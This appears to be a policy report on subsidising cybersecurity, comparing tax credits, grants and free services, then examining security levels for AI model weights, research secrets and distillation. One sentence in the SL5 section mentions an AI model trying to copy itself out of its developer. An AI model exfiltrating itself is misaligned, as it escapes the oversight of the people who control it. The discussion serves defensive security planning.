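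Adler-Milstein and Jha's *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2017) compared hospitals that could receive the payments with those that could not. Among eligible hospitals, the share with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the program began and by 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, yearly growth rose only from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The program therefore seems to have added about eight points a year. The comparison is imperfect because the ineligible hospitals were specialised and may have had less use for the records, but it is far better evidence than exists for any tax credit for security.

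The security condition had much less effect. The health department's Office for Civil Rights audited a selection of health providers, insurers and similar organisations in 2016 and 2017, and found that only 14 percent were substantially meeting their legal duty to analyse risks. Some of them had not received the payments, so the figure is not a compliance rate for the program. Still, after five years of payments, proper risk analysis was not the norm. The department's inspector general also estimated in 2017 that Medicare had paid $729 million to doctors who had not met the program's conditions.

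Medicare paid the same for a thorough risk analysis as for a form filled in just to meet the deadline. The quality of an analysis is harder to check than whether a hospital has an electronic records system, which its staff use every day. The program may even have increased the danger to patient records, since it moved millions of paper files onto computers that hackers could reach.

In 2024 the Biden administration proposed using the same sequence for security itself. Its budget would have given about 2,000 needy hospitals a total of $800 million to adopt essential protections, offered $500 million to encourage more advanced ones, and then cut Medicare payments to hospitals that lacked the essential ones. Congress did not adopt the proposal. The plan would have corrected the earlier program's main fault by paying for specific protections, as long as someone checked that the hospitals had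 them.

### Scanning, training and advice

Governments can also provide security directly. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, will scan an American organisation's internet-facing systems for known flaws for free and send regular reports. It also offers training and advice. Organisations only have to ask for this help, and they don't need profits, matching funds or a tax adviser to get it.

These services are unusually easy to test, because a later scan shows whether the owner fixed the flaw. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 warnings about devices with flaws that ransomware gangs were known to use, and in 852 cases the owner then repaired, shielded or disconnected the device. Some of these owners would have acted anyway, but a randomised experiment suggests that warnings help. For *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues found network operators whose machines still had a serious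 flaw and warned a random half of them first. About eight days later, 39.5 percent of the warned operators had begun to fix their machines, against 26.8 percent of the rest. Those warnings came from university researchers, and operators might be more or less likely to act on a government's warning.

Even so, most of the operators who received a warning had not yet acted. A scan can find a weakness, but someone at the firm still has to fix it, and a small firm may have nobody who knows how. New York addresses this by combining rules with support. In March 2026 it became the first state to set detailed minimum security rules for water systems, and it backed them with a grant fund and a team of civil servants who give technical help, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Cyber Grants for States Are Authorized but Unfunded, Officials Say* (2026).

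Free services also depend on yearly budgets. A center called MS-ISAC gave free monitoring and other help to 18,000 public bodies and infrastructure operators until the federal government withdrew part of its funding, Quinlan reported. State and local governments can now use federal grant money to pay for membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. A town may therefore have to apply for a grant and find matching funds to get help it used to receive free. CISA has also shrunk, and one member of Congress put its vacancies at about 1,100 in May 2026, MeriTalk reported.

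Small firms often do not know that free help exists. On 23 June 2026, the House passed H.R. 8880, the Small Business Cybersecurity Assistance Evaluation Act, which would direct the Government Accountability Office to study how many small businesses know about federal security help, how many use it, why these numbers vary and whether the help works. The bill's text, in the Congressional Record (2026), sets no deadline and authorises no new money. During the debate, one member cited a finding that 99 percent of small businesses use at least one technology platform but only a quarter use security tools. Maryland never found out why most firms did not use its credit, and the study would cover the same question for federal help.

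A second bill, the Cybersecurity for Small Businesses Act, would have the Small Business Administration and CISA publish guidance on good practice. It would also require clear information about which level of security certification a defence contractor needs. *Rep. Wied Introduces Bill to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Reduce Costs* (2026), from Rep. Tony Wied's office, argues that unclear rules led many small contractors to spend up to hundreds of thousands of dollars on requirements they may not have needed to meet. If so, clear instructions could save a contractor more than the $50,000 credit proposed in the 2024 draft bill, and that credit would have subsidised some of the unnecessary spending.

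### Where a credit is still the better tool

| Method | Does it reach organisations without profits? | Who chooses what to buy? | When does help arrive? | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and local grants | Yes, if they can pay their share | States, within federal rules | After approval, and sometimes after the purchase | Projects counted; effect on breaches unmeasured |
| Higher utility rates | Yes, but only utilities with cost-based rates | The utility, with the regulator's approval | Over up to five years | No applicants by September 2024 |
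| Hospital payments | Yes | The hospital, within set conditions | After the hospital attests | Strong for records, weak for security |
| Free services | Yes | The government | Soon after the request, while capacity lasts | Warnings led more operators to fix a flaw |
| Maryland's tax credit | No, because it is not refundable | The firm, from approved sellers | After the purchase and tax return | Little sign of additional purchases |

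A free security scan is the best starting point for a small firm that does not know its risks. A grant or conditional payment suits a town or nonprofit hospital better than a tax credit does, and a utility whose customers already cover its costs may need only a rule.

A tax credit suits a large, profitable company whose failure would hurt many others, such as CDK, the software supplier to car dealers. CDK could not apply for the state and local grants, and it has no regulator that sets its prices. It probably already pays for better scanning than the government offers. Waiting a year for the credit would barely matter to it.

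Such a company also knows its own systems much better than an agency. Protecting them may take hundreds of small decisions a year, and an official who had to approve each one would slow the work without improving it. A credit lets the company act immediately and covers part of every additional dollar it spends, whereas a fixed grant gives it no reason to spend beyond the approved project. With a credit, the government gives up control over what the company buys, so a credit works best where officials can define in advance what counts as security and later check that the company has it.

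## Setting the rate, base and conditions of a security credit

A legislature offering a credit to a company like CDK must settle nine things: the credit's purpose, who can claim it, which spending counts, the rate, the base, whether firms that owe no tax get cash, what proof claimants must give, when they must repay the credit, and when the credit ends. We can compare the options using the running example, ignoring income tax. A breach would cost the firm $10 million and outsiders $5 million. Without a credit, the firm spends $1.45 million on security, while the best amount for society is $2 million.

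### Purpose and eligibility

The law should state one purpose, reducing the harm that breaches do to outsiders, and specify how to check whether the credit achieves it. Otherwise officials can treat any payment as a success, as Maryland's commerce department did. GAO suggests asking who benefits from any tax break, whether it overlaps with another program, and whether direct spending would work better.

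Eligibility rules guard against giving the credit to firms whose breaches hurt few other people. In the earlier variant of the example, where a breach costs outsiders $50 million, the corrective rate would be 83 percent, and a credit on all the firm's security spending would cost the government about $4.2 million. The $5.1 million gain to society would justify that cost even if each dollar of tax did an extra $1.20 of damage to the economy. With $5 million of external harm, the same kind of credit is barely worth its cost, as calculated below. Choosing the right firms therefore matters more than fine-tuning the other terms.

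Maryland's limit of 50 employees is a poor guide to how much a firm's security failure would harm others, and it would exclude CDK. A better test would be how many other businesses would have to stop work if the firm's systems failed, or how much sensitive data it holds about people who are not its customers. The credit should also exclude any measure a regulator already requires, as FERC's order does.

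### What spending counts

Tax officials can only subsidise spending that they can verify, and this can distort what firms buy. In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) analysed a firm that buys one kind of protection that the government can verify, such as how promptly it installs updates, and another that the government can't, such as the quality of its software. They found that the effect of government pressure depends on whether the firm already buys a sound mix of the two and whether it is willing to spend more in total.

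Suppose the firm spends *x* million dollars on the verifiable kind of security and *y* million on the other kind, and its chance of a breach is 0.6/((1 + *x*)(1 + *y*)). With a budget of $2 million, the firm minimizes that chance by spending $1 million on each, which brings it to 15 percent. Now suppose the government presses the firm to spend $1.6 million on the verifiable kind.

- If the total stays at $2 million, the firm has only $0.4 million left for the other kind, and the chance of a breach rises to 16.5 percent.
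- If the firm keeps spending $1 million on the other kind and raises its budget to $2.6 million, the chance falls to 11.5 percent.

A firm that divides its security budget poorly can become safer without spending more. If it spent $0.2 million on verifiable protection and $1.8 million on the other kind, its chance of a breach would be 17.9 percent, and an even split would cut that to 15 percent. But a firm that already spent too much on verifiable protection would become less safe if the government pushed it to shift more money there. It is safer to rely on firms' willingness to spend more, because a firm that adds one kind of protection without cutting the other improves its security whatever its original mix.

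Some firms will cut back on the second kind even when their budget can grow, because the two kinds serve similar purposes. Gordon and colleagues proved that such a firm still ends up safer under two-measure versions of the original Gordon–Loeb functions, but it may not under other functions.

Their mathematics describes a rule that forces the firm to spend, whereas a credit leaves the choice to the firm. If the credit goes into the security budget, the firm can still afford everything it bought before, so a well-run firm shouldn't end up less safe. But the firm can become less safe if the finance department keeps the credit, leaves the security budget at $2 million, and tells the security team to buy whatever qualifies. The chance of a breach then rises from 15 percent to 16.5 percent, and at a one-third rate the government has paid the firm about $530,000 to make the change. To prevent this,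 the law could require a claimant's total security spending to rise, and it could define qualifying spending broadly enough to cover most of a sound mix of security measures.

Executives surveyed by Gordon and colleagues rated cost sharing, grants and tax incentives as the strongest motives to spend more on security, and technical help and faster security clearances as weak ones. The survey is limited evidence, because executives have an obvious reason to prefer money. The researchers suggest training in cost-benefit analysis for firms that don't know which security measures they need.

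A broad definition makes it hard to separate security from ordinary spending, because much of what protects a firm also serves other purposes. The US research credit has faced this problem for decades. It covers the wages of people directly engaged in research, their supplies and leased computer time, but not buildings, most equipment or overheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026). Wages made up 70 percent of qualifying costs in 2014. A security credit that left out wages would encourage firms to buy monitoring software without hiring anyone to read its alerts. If the credit covered every kind of cost, firms would have an incentive to relabel other spending as security. The example firm could reclassify $550,000 of ordinary computer spending and earn as much extra credit as if it had bought the missing protection.

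The simplest rule for staff is to count their salaries in proportion to the time they spend on security. If an engineer earns $150,000 and spends 30 percent of her time installing updates and reviewing access permissions, $45,000 of her salary would count. To spare firms from tracking every hour, the law could exclude the salaries of staff who spend less than a fifth of their time on security and count the full salaries of those who spend more than four-fifths.

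Security spending is harder to measure for cloud services because the provider often includes security in the price. If the provider charges separately for a feature such as activity logs, that charge can count. If not, the firm could claim the credit on the difference between the price of its plan and that of the cheapest plan that would meet its needs apart from security. A firm that pays $400,000 when a $340,000 plan would have met those other needs could claim on $60,000. Where no such comparison exists, the credit could cover a fixed percentage of the price, which is crude but hard to manipulate. The research credit generally counts 65 percent of payments for contract research in this way.

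### The rate

The corrective rate for the example firm is one third, the outsiders' share of the total loss. A volume credit at that rate leads the firm to spend $2 million and costs the government $667,000. The credit raises the firm's spending by $550,000, or 83 cents per dollar of credit, and the net gain to society is about $124,000.

The $667,000 is only a transfer, but raising it through taxes causes an economic loss beyond the amount raised, called the excess burden. At 19 cents for each additional dollar of tax, this loss cancels the whole gain.

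A lower rate can then do better than the corrective one, because the first additional dollars of security prevent the most harm. A 10 percent volume credit would cost $158,000 and produce a gain of $56,000, which is nearly half the maximum for about a quarter of the cost. If the excess burden were 25 cents per dollar, this credit would leave society $16,500 better off, while the one-third credit would leave it $43,000 worse off. The corrective formula gives the best rate only when raising taxes does no damage, and for a volume credit the rate it gives is better treated as an upper limit.

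The effect of a given rate depends on how strongly firms respond, which nobody has measured for security spending. For research spending, the studies in the Treasury's 2013 review found a price elasticity of about 1 or less, but the Congressional Research Service reports that recent studies have found 2 to 4. If security spending had an elasticity of 2 to 4, a 20 percent volume credit would produce between $1.80 and $2.95 of additional spending per dollar of credit, compared with $1 or less if the elasticity were 1 or less.

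The Department of Commerce rejected tax incentives in 2013 partly because they would be difficult to make large enough to persuade firms without undue cost to the government. Some companies had told the department that a credit might not save a large firm enough to matter. A volume credit has this problem because every increase in the rate also raises what the government pays for security the firm would have bought anyway.

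### The base

An incremental credit avoids most of that waste. If the base is exactly the $1.45 million the firm would have spent without the credit, a one-third credit still leads it to spend $2 million but costs only $184,000. The gain is the same $124,000, so the credit remains worthwhile until the excess burden reaches 67 cents per dollar.

Officials won't know the correct base, and the two ways of getting it wrong have very different results:

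| Credit | Firm's spending | Cost to government | Gain before excess burden | Excess burden that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of all spending | $2.00m | $667,000 | $124,000 | 19 cents |
| 10 percent of all spending | $1.58m | $158,000 | $56,000 | 35 cents |
| One third above $1.45m (correct base) | $2.00m | $184,000 | $124,000 | 67 cents |
| One third above $1.00m (base too low) | $2.00m | $333,000 | $124,000 | 37 cents |
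| One third above $1.75m (base too high) | $1.45m | $0 | $0 | – |

With a base of $1.75 million, the firm would have to spend $2 million to earn a credit of $83,000. Raising its spending from $1.45 million to $2 million would cost it $101,000 more than it would save in its own expected losses, so it would ignore the credit. Any base above about $1.70 million, which is only 17 percent too high, has the same effect. An official who is unsure of the right base should therefore set it low and accept some waste.

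The obvious way to set a base is to use the firm's spending last year, but this nearly destroys the incentive. If the firm spends an extra dollar now, a 25 percent credit pays it 25 cents. But the dollar also raises next year's base by a dollar, which lowers next year's credit by 25 cents. At a 10 percent discount rate, the firm's gain is:

0.25 − 0.25/1.10 = 0.023

The credit is worth 2.3 percent, less than a tenth of its stated rate. A firm that permanently raises its spending by a dollar a year gets 25 cents in the first year and nothing after that.

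A moving base also rewards firms for bunching their purchases. A firm that spends $1.45 million every year would earn no credit. If it instead paid $2.9 million every other year to cover two years' bills, it would collect $725,000 every two years for the same protection.

Congress made a milder version of this mistake with the research credit in 1981. The credit paid 25 percent of spending above the average of the previous three years, so each extra dollar raised the base by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years and reduced later credits. At a 10 percent discount rate, the credit was worth about 4.3 cents per extra dollar spent. GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* (1989) estimated that from 1981 to 1985 the credit produced between $1 billion and $2.5 billion of additional research at a cost of $7 billion, or 14 to 36 cents of research per dollar of cost. GAO suggested a fixed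 base that would grow with the national economy.

Later that year Congress replaced the moving average with a formula based on each firm's ratio of research to sales in the mid-1980s. This restored the incentive at first, but the ratios became outdated. Two decades later, GAO found that some firms got no credit for additional research while others got up to 13 percent, and that much of the money paid for research firms would have done anyway. Congress had also set a minimum base of half of current spending. Nearly all firms using that formula are at this minimum, so each extra dollar they spend raises their base by 50 cents and the 20 percent credit is worth only 10 percent. A newer option pays 14 percent of spending above half the three-year average, and the Congressional Research Service puts its real value at about 8 percent. It concludes that a flat credit of 8.2 percent on all research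 would give about the same incentive for about the same money.

A security credit could avoid the moving-base problem by fixing each firm's base in dollars, using records that predate any announcement of the credit. The base could then rise with average security spending in the firm's industry, which one firm can hardly influence. The starting figure would still be hard to find. Gordon and colleagues point out that American companies don't report security spending separately in their published accounts, so the firm would have to reconstruct the figure and would have a strong incentive to understate it.

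A formula would not solve this. In interviews with Gordon and colleagues, executives said their firms spent anywhere from 3 to 12 percent of their computing budgets on security. If the law set the base at 6 percent, a firm at 3 percent would have to double its spending before it earned any credit, while a firm at 12 percent would earn credit on half of its existing spending. New firms have no spending records, and a fast-growing firm will soon exceed any base drawn from its past spending. For such firms, a volume credit at a low rate may be better, provided their breaches would do enough harm to others.

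### Refundability

Making the credit refundable preserves its value for firms that owe little tax. Without refundability, a one-third credit is worth only about 21 percent, at a 10 percent discount rate, to a firm that has to wait five years before it owes enough tax to use it. The research credit partly addresses this problem. It generally cannot exceed 75 percent of a corporation's income tax, but a young firm with receipts of no more than $5 million can use up to $500,000 of it a year against payroll tax, which a firm can owe long before it makes a profit.

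A fully refundable credit reaches every firm, but it also attracts fraud because claimants don't need real profits to get money. The government should pay cash only after an independent party has confirmed that the protection exists. Countries that apply the global minimum tax on large multinationals have another reason to choose refundable credits, because these credits count as grants under that tax rather than as cuts in the firm's tax rate.

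### Paying for purchases or for a passed audit

An invoice shows that a firm bought a security product, but not that the firm turned it on. The government could instead pay firms that pass an audit against a published list of controls (specific protections, such as two-factor authentication for every administrator). MeriTalk reported that the deductions and grants NSTAC favoured in 2024 would have gone to organisations that adopt good security practices. For AI developers, RAND's measures for SL3 could serve as the list.

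Ideally the government would reward firms for how secure they are. But Gordon and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to measure this, whether by the number of breaches, the time a firm takes to find and fix them, or the total harm they do. Basing the credit on an audit is a compromise. It rewards measures that cost little, such as deleting old customer records or closing unused accounts. A one-third credit on spending would pay almost nothing for these, however much harm they prevented.

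An audit payment can also cost the government less than an incremental credit. Raising its spending on protection to $2 million would leave the example firm $101,000 worse off, so a fixed payment slightly above that would be enough to persuade it. The incremental credit costs $184,000 because it covers a third of every additional dollar, including dollars that the firm would have spent for a much smaller subsidy. But the list of required protections has to suit the firm. If it required $3 million of protection, the government would have to pay about $601,000, and the total cost to society would rise from $5.12 million to $5.25 million. The payment would also be wasted on any firm that already met the requirements.

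Firms also tend to stop at whatever level of security the audit requires. Japan's economy ministry is preparing a scheme that will rate companies' security at three, four or five stars. A firm can declare that it meets the three-star level if a security expert confirms it, but it needs an outside certifier for the fourth star. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension*, modelled a firm that gains customers as it earns stars. In their model, the firm spends exactly the minimum required for whichever level it chooses.

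In their main simulation, three stars cost 60,000 and four cost 75,000, in no particular currency. The firm moves up to four stars once about two-thirds of the market uses the ratings. When they cut the cost of three stars to 50,000 to attract more firms, the fourth star cost an extra 25,000 and the firm never moved up. The upgrade fell just short of being worthwhile, since its value to the firm reached about 24,400 at most. Their simulation also treated a cheaper third star as weaker protection, whereas a real subsidy would lower the firm's cost without changing the requirements. A government can easily avoid the problem by giving the same 10,000 to firms with four stars, which keeps the difference in cost between the levels at 15,000.

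The best arrangement for a large company is probably a credit on spending above its base, paid only after the company passes the audit. The audit confirms that basic protections work, and the credit gives the company a reason to go beyond them. The program should choose the auditor, because an auditor who depends on the company for repeat business has a reason to pass it.

The law should also make claimants report what they bought, how they calculated their base and which controls they failed. GAO found that tax returns generally don't collect the data needed to judge a tax break unless the tax authority needs the data for enforcement or Congress requires it. But reporting adds to the burden of claiming a credit. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found the burden of complying with the research credit reduced its use, and firms use the simplified version about twice as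 often as the regular one even though it is generally worth less.

### Recapture and the end date

Recapture means taking back a credit when the firm doesn't meet its conditions. Without it, the example firm could buy its extra $550,000 of protection, collect $184,000 and cancel the contracts a month later. The law could require the firm to keep each control working for five years and repay a fifth of the credit for each year it doesn't. This requirement should apply to the control rather than the product, so that a firm can replace an old tool with a better one without a penalty.

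Failing a later audit or falsifying records is a better trigger for repayment than a breach, which should not trigger it by itself. A firm can do everything on the list and still be breached, and a firm that expected to repay the credit after a breach would have a reason to hide one.

An end date forces the legislature to look at the results, but a short one makes the credit unreliable. Congress created the research credit as a temporary measure, let it lapse several times and made it permanent only in 2015. It usually restored the credit retroactively, which paid firms for research they had done without knowing whether they would get the credit. It never restored the credit for the period from July 1995 to June 1996. A manager planning a three-year security project could not count on a credit with that record.

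A term of about seven years, with an evaluation due in the fifth, would give firms time to respond and let legislators judge whether the credit works. Projects that firms begin before the end date should keep their credit. A shorter term is enough if the aim is only to tip an industry from low to high security, as with the two airlines.

### Who pays for the credit

Firms that gain from each other's security could in principle pay for it themselves, with those that benefit compensating those that do the work. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) proved in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* that no system of taxes and payments can always meet three goals at once: leading firms to the best total outcome, leaving each of them free to stay out, and needing no outside money. Any two are possible together, but all three can conflict because a firm that stays out still benefits from the protection that the others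 pay for.

One of their two counterexamples is a network in which a central firm's security protects everyone. For example, a software supplier might serve nine car dealers, with each of the ten firms facing an expected loss of $1 million. Every $100,000 the supplier spends cuts each firm's remaining expected loss by 63 percent. If it considers only its own loss, the supplier spends $230,000, which reduces each firm's expected loss to $100,000. The best amount for the group is $461,000, which reduces it to $10,000.

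The supplier would spend $230,000 more and save only $90,000, so it would need about $140,000 to agree to this. The dealers could easily afford that, because they would save $810,000 between them. But if one dealer refused to pay, the rest of the group would still want nearly as much protection, so the refuser's expected loss would rise only from $10,000 to about $11,100. No dealer would therefore pay more than $1,100 to take part. Together they would offer $10,000, which is $130,000 less than the supplier would need.

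Naghizadeh and Liu's second counterexample is a large group whose safety depends on its least protected member, and the payments fall short there too. But they also found cases in which all three conditions hold, for instance where a firm that left would have to provide most of the protection itself because the others would stop providing it.

A credit funded from general revenue is not budget-balanced. Firms can ignore it, but taxpayers must cover the shortfall and bear the excess burden of the taxes that fund it. How much they pay depends on the credit's design. A volume credit at the supplier's corrective rate of 90 percent would cost about $414,000, almost three times what the supplier needs.

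The government could instead make participation compulsory and charge each dealer $15,600. That would cover the whole $140,000 and leave every dealer about $74,000 better off. A levy suits an industry whose members clearly depend on one supplier. It is much harder to design when the people at risk are hospital patients or strangers whose data the firm holds, so general revenue is the more practical source of funding in those cases.

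## What it takes to protect model weights and research secrets

To decide whether an AI developer has earned a tax credit, an auditor needs a list of the protections the developer should have. RAND (2024) drew up one of the first detailed lists for model weights after interviewing 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. It sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and matched a security level to each class.

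| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources for one operation | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-factor login, regular software updates, restricted access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, guarded data centres, security tests by outsiders |
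| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider's access | Few people with access, constant monitoring, a programme to detect disloyal staff |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, protection of the weights while they are in use |
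| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it. States are more dangerous than the budgets suggest, because they also have tools, legal cover and access to communications that they have built up over decades. According to RAND, if a company has only ordinary protection, an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and using a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states have more than an 80 percent chance.

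RAND counted 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. Many work independently of each other, so a company with excellent security software gains little if it leaves a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. This is Varian's weakest-link problem, in which overall security depends on the least protected part, inside a single firm. A tax credit that covered software but not guards or staff vetting could leave the weights almost as exposed as before.

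A developer at SL2 has no particular defence against its own employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. To reach SL3, it has to cut the number of people with access to the weights and let those who remain use them only through software that makes copying difficult. Some of the experts said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary or unworkable.

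Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Some called such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A limit can slow theft because the weights are much larger than the text the model sends to customers. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the computers serve 1,000 customers at once, each receiving 200 characters a second. The computers then need to send only 200 kilobytes a second, and a thief held to that speed would need about 116 days to extract the weights. If the same computers served 100,000 customers, the limit would have to be 100 times higher, and the theft would take about 28 hours. Either group of experts could therefore be right, depending on how many customers share one copy of the model.

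The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. A few thought SL3 would be enough to stop every attacker, while a few others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. A government that subsidises SL4 would therefore be paying for measures whose value specialists dispute.

### Standards for SL3 and SL5

RAND offered its levels in 2024 as guidelines and warned against treating them as a compliance regime. A tax credit needs something more exact, which now exists for SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, contains 262 security controls adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the US government's standards agency. The controls cover the 31 methods of attack that RAND considers most feasible for organised criminals and insiders. RAND designed them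 so that a developer could adopt them step by step within six to 12 months, though the time would depend on how much the developer already had in place.

SL5 takes much longer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft published in March for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from AI companies. The draft's 43 controls deal mainly with buildings, hardware and staff that a company must plan years ahead. The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to adopt it now.

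Under the draft, a developer would build and train its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would sit in separate enclaves, each in a single building, where only tested and approved code could run. The physical connection out of an enclave would be too slow to carry the weights away, even if every other protection failed. Staff would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Developers that now train one model across several distant sites might be unable to work this way. Thiergart and colleagues list this problem among their open questions.

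The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. These rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and entrances with two sets of interlocking doors. Nobody could bring in a wireless device. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter without an escort, and they would always have to be in pairs.

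An isolated network also cannot serve paying customers over the internet. The draft mainly concerns companies close to automating their own AI research, for which a model would be worth more as an internal researcher than as a product. A company that wanted to sell access to the same model would need another way to protect it. RAND concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products could not yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and called for more research on serving customers at SL5.

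Even a company willing to accept these conditions might fall short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private firm can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against the best state hackers. Many of the defences against spies in their draft would also hinder an AI model that tried to copy itself out of the company, but the draft contains none specific to that danger.

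### Why research secrets are harder to guard

A developer can keep its weights on a few servers and count the copies, but a training technique may exist in code, in a planning document, in a chat between colleagues and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models, which is hugely valuable yet compact enough that it could leak through an overheard phone call. Limits on outgoing data protect a file of several terabytes but don't stop someone from leaking a technique that can be described in a few sentences.

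They found 44 ways to obtain research secrets, including six that RAND's work on weights had not covered. These six include drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, reading screens over their shoulders, and learning from former employees. The specialists they consulted worried most about human sources of this kind, and thought that even the weakest attackers could use some of them, such as former employees.

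These secrets are worth a lot to a rival. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who gained a year's worth of such techniques could therefore train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power. But the value fades when others discover the same things, and some techniques give their inventor an advantage for only a few weeks, so spending heavily to protect those would make little sense.

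Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, which face the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5:

| Insight level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection, monitoring of key computers | Minimal |
| 2 | Sensitive work shared only with the teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| 3 | Formal compartments for each set of secrets, labelled documents, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
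| 4 | Shielded rooms, review of publications and social media posts, strict rules on foreign travel, remote work only from approved places | Severe |
| 5 | No remote work on protected secrets, no one in more than one top compartment, travel restrictions, living quarters on site | Researchers work much as they would in a secret government programme |

The higher security levels rely mainly on compartments. If each researcher knows only one part of how a model is made, a single spy cannot steal the whole method. But AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which the fifth level would forbid in the most sensitive work. Publication reviews at the fourth level would slow the exchange of ideas with universities and other companies, and some researchers might leave for employers who let them publish.

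The specialists disagreed about whether the secrets are worth the cost of strong protection, though they did not dispute that it is costly or that stopping a capable state requires it. Most of those with a background in intelligence considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential, while some from ordinary computer security questioned whether the rooms justify their cost.

A company can protect its weights and its secrets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its secrets at the second. That combination may also suit a government deciding what to subsidise, because stolen weights pose a clearer danger to outsiders than stolen secrets do. Protecting weights also protects some secrets, because a thief who has the weights can work out part of how the company made them.

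### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy many of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the competitor asks the model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy has different weights and is usually only an approximation, and the competitor needs its own computing power to train it. Even perfect server security would not prevent distillation, because the developer sells access to the model's answers.

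The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models. The inquiry was not neutral, since the committee's chairman had already accused China of using distillation to undercut American leadership when he announced the investigation in May, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. It is also hard to tell how much of a model's ability came from distillation when its makers have done their own research.

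Distillation can be legitimate, as when developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The lawmakers object to companies that use fraudulent accounts, hide behind networks of intermediaries or break an American developer's terms of service. They also worry that the copies lack the original's safeguards. If so, distillation, like theft, could harm people who never dealt with the developer.

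RAND's list includes a few measures against distillation. At SL3, a developer monitors suspicious questions and limits how many a customer can ask from one login. Such a limit does little against someone with thousands of accounts, and tightening it would annoy the developer's best customers. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's answers among the things SL5 should protect, and protecting them is much easier on a network that no customer can reach.

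A credit for weight security would therefore do little to stop distillation, and it might lead some competitors to switch from theft to distillation. That would still be an improvement, because competitors cannot distill a model that the developer has not released, and a thief who has the weights can remove safeguards that a remote customer cannot.

### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said neither was fully at SL3, Gupta reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, the report gave no evidence that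 Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

Anthropic's statements support at least part of this. According to Gupta, the company acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop state hackers, so Anthropic is evidently below SL4. SL3 includes stopping insiders, which makes Rosen's view plausible for Anthropic. The evidence on OpenAI is weaker because it comes only from Rosen and the two unnamed sources.

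The potential harm from model theft has since grown. In the same week, the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. If a stolen model helped a foreign government read other people's messages or bank transfers, the developer would bear almost none of the loss.

OpenAI responded that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, Protothema reported. Anthropic said protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security that required companies and the government to work together.

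Anthropic had announced larger changes a few days earlier. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January to meet a higher standard of safety and security first, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company has set up highly restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its secrets. It is replacing some outside suppliers' software with its own. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

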